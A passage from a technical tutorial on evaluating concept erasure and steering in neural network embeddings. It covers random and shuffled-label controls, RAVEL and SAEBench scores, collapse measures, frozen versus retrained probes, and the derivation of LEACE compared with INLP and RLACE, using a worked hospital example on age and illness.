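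As with the steering curves, the random edit should therefore move the embedding as far as the targeted one does. Removing more random directions can achieve this, as can measuring how far the targeted edit moves each embedding, |h′ − h|, and moving the embedding that far in a random direction. The table contains a rough version of this comparison. Removing 240 random directions gave a cosine of 0.83, close to the 0.81 of mean projection for syntactic role. The random edit lowered the model's score by 2.7 points and the targeted one lowered it by 12.4. The conclusion that BERT uses syntactic role still holds, although perhaps a fifth of the loss comes from the size of the edit.

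One random edit isn't enough for comparison, because chance could then decide whether a property appears to matter. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only a few random directions of the embedding. With as few as three directions, accuracy could match the original model's or fall far below it, depending on which directions were drawn. With 19 random edits, a targeted edit that was no different from a random one would have only a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than all of them.

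Shuffled labels are a stricter control than a random direction, because a direction fitted to them tends to align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Researchers randomly reassign the labels "older" and "younger" among the patients, compute a concept direction from them, and suppress it in the usual way. The shuffled labels define no concept, so any damage comes from the procedure. If one direction carries 97% of the variance and three others carry 1% each, removing a random direction removes 25% of the variance on average, but removing a difference in means computed from shuffled labels removes about 80%. If the real labels do no more damage to off-target concepts than the shuffled ones, the damage is little evidence that the concepts are entangled.

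### RAVEL

The tests above measure only the predicted word. A selective edit should also leave specific other facts unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts about things such as cities, using attributes like a city's country, language and continent.

In a typical test, Llama 2 7B, an open language model, completes "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the part of the embedding that is supposed to represent the continent, and insert it into the embedding for Paris. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". This test replaces a concept instead of removing it, which has the advantage that the inserted value is one the model really produces. The combination of Paris with Asia may still be unusual.

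Two scores measure the results. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the new value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute for which the answer stays correct, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

On cities and other items not used in training, replacing the whole embedding scored 40.5%, a sparse autoencoder 48.6%, and the best method 60.1%. The best method searches for a set of directions using training examples of both the intended change and the facts that should stay the same. A similar method that used only examples of the intended change scored 56.5%.

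An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, which gives a Disentangle score of 50%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The sparse autoencoder scores slightly worse than no edit, even though it may have changed many target answers. Reporting Cause and Iso separately avoids this confusion.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude, though language and continent were separable. In one result, editing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Some of these side effects may not be errors. If a model represented Paris as being in Japan, it might reasonably infer that Parisians speak Japanese. An off-target concept that depends on the target can change even when the edit is precise, so it is a poor test of selectivity unless researchers measure it before the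 model makes that inference.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, include one that comes closer to the steering curves. Targeted probe perturbation uses several classes from one category, such as four professions mentioned in short biographies, and trains a probe for each. For every class i, it sets the N most relevant SAE features to zero and records D_ij, the drop in accuracy of the probe for class j. The score is

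TPP = average over i of [D_ii − average over j ≠ i of D_ij].

If zeroing the features for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other three probes' accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points, the contribution is 20 − 2 = 18 points, or 0.18. As with excess selectivity in the steering curves, a score of zero can mean either that all the probes lost the same amount of accuracy or that none changed.

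Karvonen and colleagues chose to set features to zero because this is more demanding than steering. Strengthening a few important features may change a model's behavior, but removing a concept requires editing every feature that represents it. Small edits therefore score low. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.025 with 10 features set to zero, 0.094 with 50 and 0.345 with 500.

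Chanin recommends against using this test to rank SAEs. With 500 features, the score fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 features, the score had no correlation with quality in artificial data whose true features were known. This is strong evidence against using the test to rank SAEs, but weaker evidence against using the same subtraction to describe a single edit, where the question is how far each probe fell. The individual drops should still be reported with the score, because an average can hide a large one. If a close relative of the target loses 30 points and nine other concepts lose none, the average off-target loss is only 3 points.

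Chanin also checked whether the tests could detect a broken dictionary. He shuffled the directions of an SAE's features, so each feature was still active on the same inputs but had another feature's direction. A test that only detects concepts from a few features gave 0.857 instead of 0.858, but the overall RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so detection tests can't replace interventions here. An edit with no effect would get 0.5, so the broken dictionary must have disturbed many other attributes as well.

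### Measures of collapse that need no labels

These tests cover only labelled concepts, so an edit could preserve age, sex and medication but still destroy information that nobody tested for. Two measures of the embeddings' overall geometry help detect such damage.

The average pairwise cosine is the average of hᵢ·hⱼ/(|hᵢ||hⱼ|) over all pairs of embeddings from different inputs. It rises towards 1 when an edit is too strong. The value before the edit is an essential baseline, because embeddings often lie far from the origin and so already have a positive average cosine.

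Effective rank measures how many dimensions the embeddings really use. We first find the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix) and calculate the share pᵢ of the total variance along each one. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.386, and the effective rank is exp(1.386) = 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.2. The ordinary rank, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used, is 4 in both cases because it counts every direction with any variance, so it would not detect a collapse that leaves a little variation in every direction.

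The two measures respond to different kinds of damage:

- Subtracting the same vector from every embedding can raise the average cosine but leaves effective rank unchanged, because the differences between the embeddings stay the same. Damage may follow at the next normalisation, so it makes sense to repeat both measurements there.
- Shrinking all the differences to a tenth of their size also leaves effective rank unchanged, because the shares stay the same. The average cosine rises if the embeddings lie around a point away from the origin.
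- Removing a dominant direction can raise effective rank. In the example above, projecting out the direction with 97% of the variance leaves three equal shares, so effective rank increases from 1.2 to 3 even though almost all the variance has gone.

Reports of effective rank should therefore include the total variance before and after the edit. The variance is also needed when all the embeddings become identical, because it is then zero and effective rank is undefined.

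Neither measure identifies what the edit removed. Even a perfectly selective removal usually changes both. For example, if 128 directions have equal variance, projecting one out lowers effective rank from 128 to 127. A change is a sign of collapse only if it is much larger than removing the target requires. An edit can also erase a small but important off-target concept without visibly changing either measure.

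### Choosing the off-target concepts

A test with unrelated off-target concepts is easy to pass. In the image generators of section three, checking only random concepts, and not similar ones, would have made the erasure look very selective. For age in brain recordings, a reasonable list of off-target concepts would include disease, which may be correlated with age; the frequency of the alpha rhythm, which changes as children grow up; and something with no obvious connection to age, such as the make of the recording device.

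Researchers should choose their measures and controls before seeing the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave relatively unaffected. Researchers who choose afterwards from enough off-target concepts can almost always find one that the removal left intact.

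### Comparing methods at the same target reduction

A weak edit usually does less damage than a strong one, so comparing two methods at arbitrary settings can favour the one that removes less. Suppose method A lowers the target's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.55 and an off-target score by 0.06, while method B lowers the target's AUROC only to 0.75 and the off-target score by 0.03. B does less off-target damage, but it also lowers the target's AUROC by less than half as much as A does. If strengthening B until the target's AUROC reaches 0.55 lowers the off-target score by 0.10, A is the better method.

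RAVEL illustrates this trade-off. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause and 0.018 for isolation, but only 0.001 for their average. The two scores must therefore have moved in opposite directions, with some runs changing the target more at the cost of the other attributes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a weaker version of this pattern for five SAEs trained from different seeds. The standard deviations were 0.018 and 0.021 for the two scores and 0.009 for their average, which would have been about 0.014 if the scores were independent. Someone who looked only at isolation might conclude that one seed was more selective when it had only produced a weaker edit.

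Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* because the strength setting α means something different for each steering method. They compared methods at the same normalised distance between the original and edited embeddings. This is a good way to compare a targeted edit with a random one. When two methods both remove the target, it seems better to compare them at the same reduction in the target, because a user wants a certain level of removal and doesn't care how far the embedding moves.

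In one version of an experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, BERT could see the word it had to predict. A probe for syntactic role had an accuracy of 14.33% both after mean projection and after LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% after mean projection and to 86.8% after LEACE. LEACE therefore preserved more of the model's performance for the same removal of the target, at least as far as the probe could measure it. Repeated projection lowered probe accuracy further, to 9.7%, but reduced word prediction accuracy to 8.7%.

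### Uncertainty across people and seeds

A difference between two scores may be due to chance. For Chanin's SAE, the Cause scores from two single runs of the RAVEL test would need to differ by 0.075 for the difference to be reliable at the usual 95% level. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features, the threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single run of that test would be weak evidence of which of two similar SAEs is better.

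Brain recordings add another source of error, because all the embeddings from one patient are similar. If a hospital scores each second of a 34-minute recording, every patient contributes 2,040 embeddings. Treating these as independent could make the standard error up to √2,040, or about 45, times too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients at random with replacement, calculate how far the target and off-target scores fall in that sample, and repeat this about a thousand times. The spread of the results shows whether the two falls differ by more than chance would explain. Patients used to find the concept direction should be excluded from this test, since the direction can fit features specific to them.

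This covers variation between patients, but the results can also vary with the random seeds used to find the direction and train the SAE. A study should repeat both steps with new seeds and report the ranges alongside the scores. If an edit is selective with three seeds and destructive with two, the average score doesn't describe either outcome.

### Reading the measurements together

No single measurement is enough to classify an edit. The target score shows whether the edit affected the concept, the off-target scores show which other concepts it damaged, and the collapse measures help to show whether the damage was general. The collapse measures are the average cosine, effective rank and total variance, preferably taken after the next normalisation. In the table below, "falls" means a fall that exceeds the one produced by a random edit of the same length by more than the uncertainty across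 people and seeds.

Some results don't fit any of the rows. If the target score stays high while an off-target score falls, the edit probably used the wrong direction. If every score falls but the collapse measures hardly change, the labelled concepts may all share a few directions, or the edit may have produced embeddings that the later layers can't process. In both cases, adding more off-target concepts and checking the network's own output helps.

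| Target score | Off-target scores | Collapse measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | All stay high, including those of close relatives | Change little | Selective removal |
| Falls | Fall for related concepts, stay high for unrelated ones | Change little | Entanglement |
| Falls | Fall for nearly all concepts | Cosine rises towards 1, or effective rank or total variance falls sharply | General collapse |
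| Stays high | Stay high | Change little | No effect |

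## Does a fallen probe score show that the concept is gone?

When a probe's score falls after an edit, it is tempting to conclude that the concept has gone. For a doctor who suppresses age in a network for brain recordings, this could mean any of three claims, each with its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The old probe no longer reads age | Apply a probe trained before the edit |
| No new probe can recover age | Train new probes, linear and nonlinear, on the edited embeddings |
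| The diagnosis no longer depends on age | Run the remaining layers and compare the diagnoses |

If the edited embeddings contain no information about age, and the later layers have no other source for it, the diagnosis can't depend on age. But a diagnosis that doesn't depend on age doesn't show that the information is gone, because the later layers may ignore it. A frozen probe, trained before the edit, can fail even when the embeddings still contain the information and the diagnosis still depends on it. The steering curves of Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues show only whether such probes fail.

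### Why a frozen probe can fail while the information remains

Suppose a probe for age uses only the first number of each embedding in the four-patient example. That number is 1 for the younger patients and 4 for the older ones, so the probe has an AUROC of 1. If we set the first number to zero for everyone, the probe gives all four patients the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. But the second number is still 1 for the younger patients and 5 for the older ones, so a new probe that uses it has an AUROC of 1. Removing the direction that a probe uses always reduces that probe's AUROC to 0.5, whatever else the embedding contains.

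The result can be worse if the probe learned a feature correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Suppose its training data contained only the younger, healthy patient and the older, ill one. The probe could predict age perfectly from the third number, which measures illness. Projecting out its direction would lower its score to 0.5, but it would remove all information about illness and leave the information about age intact. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that repeated projection, the method of amnesic probing, can fail in this way. Under the paper's assumptions, the first projection removes a feature needed for the main task and leaves the concept's own features unchanged.

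Information can also move to another part of the embedding. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examines networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Later training can make concepts from an earlier task seem to disappear, but some reappear when the researchers translate the new embedding back into the old format, and a classifier can still predict some of the rest from the new embedding. The paper counts a concept as lost only if both methods fail to find it.

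### What score a new probe should fall to

Chance accuracy is not always the right baseline for a new probe's score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven methods for making image networks forget a class of images. Several methods looked successful when judged by the networks' outputs, but new linear probes could still identify the class from the embeddings. However, a probe also identified 45.1% of the class's images in a comparison network retrained without that class. A class can therefore be partly readable from embeddings even if the network never learned it, so a similar score after an edit would not show that the edit had failed.

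Correlated concepts also raise the score to expect after a concept is removed. In the hospital with 100 patients from section three, most of the older patients were ill and most of the younger ones healthy, so illness alone predicts age with an AUROC of 0.80. If an edit removes age perfectly and preserves illness, a new age probe will use illness and still score 0.80. Lowering this score to 0.5 would require removing illness too. A fair test would compare the new probe with one that receives only the illness labels, or use a sample balanced so that illness doesn't predict age.

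### The case for frozen probes

Frozen probes are defensible because the rest of the network is frozen too. The later layers were trained on the original embeddings and aren't retrained after an edit. A new probe may find age in a direction that no later layer uses, which is irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on age. A frozen probe measures how well a classifier trained on the original embeddings can still detect the concept after the edit. However, its result applies to the later layers only if they use the concept in a similar way, and the best directions for probing are often poor ones for steering.

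The defence doesn't apply to privacy. When a hospital shares embeddings but wants to hide the patients' ages, anyone who receives the embeddings can train a new probe for age.

A frozen probe is the stricter test for off-target concepts. If an edit moves the information about illness to another direction, a new probe may read illness as well as before even though the later layers can't. A cautious test of selectivity would therefore train a new probe for the target concept and keep the frozen probes for the off-target ones. The steering curves use frozen probes for both, so they can overstate how much of the target concept was removed. The selective removal of age from SleepFM would be more convincing if a new age probe also failed.

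### When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds

Even a new linear probe can miss information that is easy to recover in another way. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the concept is present when their product is positive:

| Embedding | Concept | Linear probe's score | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present | w₁ + w₂ | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Present | −(w₁ + w₂) | 1 |
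| (1, −1) | Absent | w₁ − w₂ | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Absent | −(w₁ − w₂) | −1 |

Both groups have the same average, (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to remove. No choice of weights helps a linear probe either. If (1, 1) scores higher than (1, −1), then (−1, −1) scores lower than (−1, 1), because both scores change sign. Every correct ranking comes with an incorrect one, so the AUROC is always 0.5. The product x₁x₂ separates the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. (Accuracy would be misleading here, since a threshold that picks out only (1, 1) classifies three of the four embeddings correctly.)

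Later layers can easily use such a concept. The expression |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), the next layer can compute this expression with four ReLU units. A network's output could therefore depend entirely on a concept that no linear probe detects.

Guarantees against linear readers don't cover this case. LEACE would leave these four embeddings unchanged because their class averages are already equal. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that nonlinear probes can readily recover a concept after linear erasure. The second reader can be simple. According to *LEACE* (2023), a linear classifier with several classes can leak the removed information through its output probabilities to another classifier that takes them as input.

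The groups in the example differ in how the two numbers vary together. Their covariance is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses one step to remove differences in covariance and another to remove differences in averages.

Removing the product x₁x₂ can also require damaging other concepts. Suppose x₁ is positive for older patients and x₂ is positive for ill ones. Anyone who can recover both numbers can multiply them, so no edit can hide the product from every probe and still preserve both age and illness.

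A nonlinear probe also has to be retrained after the embeddings are edited. Avitan and colleagues train a small neural network to find the target concept, edit the embeddings to mislead it, and train a replacement from scratch after every eight rounds of edits, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one. Even if the last probe fails, that doesn't prove the information is gone, since a different type of probe or more data might find it.

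A nonlinear probe may also fail because the edit destroyed most of the embedding. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the target concept became steadily harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions. Training the same type of probe on off-target concepts helps check whether they are still readable.

### Signals that survive behind a silent output

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, created a case in which the surviving information is known exactly. They trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into an embedding of four and then reconstruct them. Each of the 16 numbers measures one feature, which is present in 10% of the inputs. Two of the features, A and B, had opposite directions in the embedding. The researchers then trained the output layer to stop reporting B, without changing the embedding, and compared this with edits to the embedding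 itself. These are the averages for 30 networks:

| Intervention | AUROC of the output for B | Error in reconstructing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Train the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.020 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| Apply LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |

Training the output layer removed nothing from the embedding, where a new linear probe still detects B with an AUROC of 0.867. It appeared to be the most selective intervention because, in the outputs, B fell to chance and A was unaffected. The two methods that edited the embedding more than doubled the error for A, because A and B lie on the same axis.

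B's output is ReLU(s + b), where s is a weighted sum of the embedding and b is a constant. Training made s + b negative for almost every input, so ReLU turned it into zero. For instance, if s is 0.5 for one input and 0.2 for another, both outputs are zero when b is −0.6. Changing b to −0.1 gives outputs of 0.4 and 0.1, so the ranking reappears. When Samanta and colleagues restored only b to an earlier value in 100 networks, the average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, with the output detecting B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

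A larger output alone would not have shown that B was recoverable. The researchers also tried replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns the hidden negative values into positive ones. This increased B's output, but the output was usually even larger when B was absent, so the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A recovery test must therefore include inputs without the target. A small output can also still indicate whether B is present. In networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, suppression reduced B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851.

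The outcome changed when the training could also alter the embedding. B's contribution to the embedding shrank to about 1% of its original length, and restoring the constant no longer helped. A new linear probe scored 0.511, but boosted trees, a more flexible type of classifier, still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722. Adding noise equal to 10% of the embedding's original typical size lowered the trees' score to 0.502. Before suppression, they scored 0.915 with the same noise.

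The trees may have succeeded because most features are absent from any given input. All 15 other features are absent in 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of inputs. For these inputs, the embedding is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A classifier that detected only this difference and guessed on all other inputs would have an AUROC of about 0.68. This would also explain why a little noise is enough to hide B. Such a faint signal could still reveal private information even if it has little effect on later layers, so whether B counts as removed depends on the purpose.

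B's contribution shrank mainly because B interfered with the predictions of the other 15 outputs, not because of the penalty on B's own output. Training only those 15 outputs shrank the contribution just as much, but it kept its original length when the researchers set B to zero in the inputs during this training. These results come from small networks with artificial data, and restoring the constant required a saved copy of its earlier value. Still, they are a clear reason to test the embedding with new probes before concluding that a concept is gone because an output no longer detects it.

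### Probe shifts that barely change the output

A probe's score can also change a lot after an edit that hardly affects the network. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce the gaps in error rates between groups of speakers in three speech recognition models, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. HuBERT, for example, had a word error rate of 12.0% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers. The researchers used differences in means and linear probes to compute directions from groups with more errors to groups with fewer. They added these directions to the embeddings of recordings from the group with more errors, then applied saved probes at the later layers.

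In one test, the researchers steered Wav2Vec2 from male towards female speakers. At the next layer, the share of male speakers' recordings that the probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the probe classified 40.6% of the steered recordings as female, compared with 39.7% without steering, so the later layers had almost completely undone the shift.

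This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar shift in Whisper lasted. The share of male speakers' recordings classified as female rose from 5.5% to 99.9% after the edit and was still 96.5% at the last layer. Yet the word error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

Bourrel and colleagues explored many settings before selecting the 22 tests they report, which probably makes steering look better than it is. In nine of these tests, the 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate was entirely below zero, meaning fewer errors. The largest reduction was 0.68 points, for HuBERT on Spanish speakers, whose gap to English speakers was 8.7 points. That result came from only 36 recordings.

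These experiments shifted a concept instead of removing it, but the same problem applies to suppression. A change in a saved probe's score shows that an edit moved the embedding along a direction that affects that score. Supporting a claim about the network's behavior also requires measuring the probe score at the last layer and the output itself, and running the random and shuffled-label controls from the previous section. The study did not include these controls, so even the small improvements might have nothing to do with the speakers' group.

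Erasing a concept can affect a model's behavior more clearly than its probe scores. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation from the sixth layer of BERT lowered accuracy on one test from 59% to 45.7%. But only 8 of the paper's 11 checks confirmed that the effects were specific to the erased concept.

### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not correct

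Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined mistakes by Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on multiple-choice medical questions. The model answered each question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled the long incorrect ones "overthinking", since the model could evidently answer the question. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always choosing the more common type would give 66.7%. Averaged across the two types, the probe's accuracy was only 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5%.

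Liu then tried to correct the errors by moving embeddings towards those of correct answers. None of 29 settings, which varied the direction, layer and strength, reliably improved accuracy on a test set of 1,273 questions. The edits changed 38 to 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, so weakness alone doesn't explain the failure. Corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out in the targeted versions, while steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

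Removing the overthinking direction by projecting out the difference in means also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, the same projection lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing a random direction raised it by 0.3 points on average across ten directions. Liu concludes that the damage is specific to the overthinking direction, and that this direction either overlaps with what the model needs for correct reasoning or is itself necessary for it.

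The random edits were probably too weak a control, as in some of the BERT tests in the previous section, because a single random direction carries so little of the embedding's length. It would also help to measure the loss separately on questions where the model doesn't overthink. A loss there would be off-target damage, which a probe for overthinking alone would not reveal.

Another experiment suggests that the failure may come from the type of edit. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move overthinking embeddings towards the average correct one, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. The edit corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. The result needs repeating, because the unedited model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. If further runs confirm it, the model's later layers can respond to this information even though fixed linear edits failed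 to correct the errors.

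## Can an erasure be computed that leaves everything else intact?

Since 2023, researchers have had a formula for the smallest linear edit that hides a concept from newly trained linear probes. Even this edit can do damage, because when two concepts are correlated, no method can remove one completely and keep all of the other.

The hospital with 100 patients from section three shows why. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Here x₁ is 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones, and x₂ is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. As before, most older patients are ill and most younger ones are healthy. Both numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They have the same sign for 80 patients and opposite signs for 20, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The concept to erase is age, and its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio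 1 to 0.6.

### Repeated and adversarial projection

The repeated projection in amnesic probing is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and dates from 2020. In the hospital example, a probe can predict age from x₁ alone, so the first round removes x₁ and leaves (0, x₂). But x₂, which encodes illness, still predicts age correctly for 80% of the patients, so a new probe uses it. The second round then removes x₂ and leaves (0, 0). INLP destroys the whole embedding here because each round removes the direction that the current probe uses, which is (1, 0) in the first round, rather than the direction (1, 0.6) along which the averages of the two age groups differ.

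*LEACE* reports an experiment that removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own closed-form method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changes the conclusion about where BERT uses this information.

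RLACE, from 2022, chooses the projection by anticipating the next probe. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor and an edit that may remove only a limited number of directions. In symbols, RLACE looks for

max over P of (min over w of the loss of a probe w on Ph),

where P is the projection. The inner minimum is the best that any linear probe can do after the edit, and the outer maximum makes this best result as poor as possible. If RLACE may remove one direction in the hospital example, it has to choose (1, 0.6), because any other choice leaves the probe something to use.

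RLACE finds its solution by gradual optimisation, which is slow and may stop slightly short of the goal. In a test that removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, RLACE made a small edit that almost hid gender. LEACE hid gender completely from logistic regression and was about 100 times faster.

### The condition and the formula of LEACE

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It requires that every number in the edited embedding have zero covariance with the concept. For a concept Z that is either present (1) or absent (0), the covariance with the embedding's i-th number is

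Cov(hᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1)·(E[hᵢ | Z = 1] − E[hᵢ]).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when examples with the concept have the same average embedding as all examples together. Examples without the concept then have that same average too.

Making the groups' average embeddings equal defeats a linear probe because the probe's average score for a group is its score for the group's average embedding. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have the same average score, the probe can't do better than giving every embedding that score. Conversely, if an edit leaves the averages different, a linear probe can always learn something from them.

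Many edits meet this condition, including one that sets every embedding to zero. LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding, and subtracting it centres the data. W is the whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the numbers in the embedding so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original coordinates. Subtracting the result from h removes the concept.

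For a single present-or-absent concept, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − s·[q·(h − μ)]/(q·s),  with q = Σ⁻¹s,

where s is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The vector q is the best linear probe in the least-squares sense. LEACE therefore measures the concept with a probe but moves the embedding along the difference in means. This fits the finding of Sadeghi and Becker that the best directions for detecting a concept differ from the best ones for steering it.

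In the hospital, s points along (1, 0.6) and q along (1, 0), so the probe's reading is just x₁. LEACE subtracts x₁·(1, 0.6) from each embedding, which gives

h′ = (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁).

| Patients | Number | x₂ before | Second number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ill | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Older, healthy | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Younger, ill | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Younger, healthy | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

The average for the older patients is (40 × 0.4 − 10 × 1.6)/50 = 0, and the average for the younger patients is also 0, so the edit meets the condition. The variance of the second number falls by 36%, from 1 to 0.64.

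### What "least change" means

These are the results of the different methods in the hospital, writing r for x₂ − 0.6x₁:

| Method | Edited embedding | Average squared change | Can a new linear probe learn age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0, x₂) | 1.00 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.00 | No |
| Projecting out the difference in means | (−0.44r, 0.74r) | 1.53 | No |
| LEACE | (0, r) | 1.36 | No |

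Projecting out the difference in means preserves the same information as LEACE, since both leave only multiples of r, but it moves the embeddings further. An ordinary projection removes the concept at a right angle, while LEACE can slant its projection and use what remains to rebuild part of what it removed. In an example from *LEACE*, x₁ is random, z is a concept unrelated to it, both are 1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + z. An ordinary projection has to set x₂ to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which contains no information about z, and the average squared change is only 1.

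LEACE also makes the smallest change however we weight the directions of the embedding, which matters because we usually don't know which directions the later layers need. Even if we give weight only to the direction of some off-target probe, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change in that probe's scores among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that meet the condition. In the hospital example, the mean squared change in the illness reading is 0.36 for LEACE and 0.40 for projecting out the difference in means. The guarantee covers concepts that nobody has labelled, but it only minimizes the change in their scores and doesn't ensure that the scores stay accurate.

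A hospital that knows each patient's age can do even better with a variant called Oracle LEACE, which subtracts from each embedding the difference between the average for the patient's age group and the overall average. Suppose an embedding is one number, the sum of the concept and unrelated variation. Ordinary LEACE has to replace this number with its overall average, while Oracle LEACE removes the concept and keeps the variation. Oracle LEACE needs the label of every new recording, so it suits experiments but not hiding a concept that the hospital doesn't know.

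The slanted projection can lengthen embeddings, which an ordinary one can't do. In early experiments that applied LEACE at many layers, the embeddings of some models grew until the calculation failed. The fix was to blend in enough of an ordinary projection to keep the total variance from growing. The blend still meets the condition, since any weighted average of two matrices that remove the covariance also removes it.

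### Why no method can keep what two concepts share

LEACE has to alter x₂, which measures illness, because x₂ covaries with age. If it left x₂ alone, a new probe could still use illness to predict age. Any linear reading that still equals x₂ has the same covariance with age, and so violates the condition. LEACE produces the closest reading that doesn't covary with age, and its correlation with the original illness reading is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

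Every ill patient in the table above still scores higher than every healthy one, so illness remains perfectly readable. This is possible only because LEACE doesn't remove age completely. A nonlinear probe could recover illness from the second number and then use illness to guess age.

Complete removal would lower illness accuracy much more. If the embedding contained no information about age, any classifier would have to label the same share q of older and younger patients ill. Since 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones are ill, it would misclassify at least |q − 0.8| of the older group and |q − 0.2| of the younger. These add up to at least 0.6, and the two groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least 30%. No classifier could therefore predict illness with more than 70% accuracy.

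*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the group averages are equal. In the hospital example, a random older patient outscores a random younger one on x₂ after LEACE with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A new probe trained in the usual way would give x₂ a weight of zero and miss this, but a saved probe that reads x₂ would have an AUROC of 0.64 for age. An AUROC slightly above 0.5 after LEACE therefore doesn't necessarily mean the calculation was faulty.

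The right edit depends on what the hospital wants. If the doctor fits LEACE on an age-balanced sample, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the result is (0, x₂). This leaves illness intact, but age is still predictable from illness in the full group of patients. The edit is therefore appropriate for testing whether a diagnosis uses age itself, but not for hiding patients' ages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws a similar distinction between removing the covariance across the whole dataset and removing it separately within each category of the main task, here the ill and the healthy.

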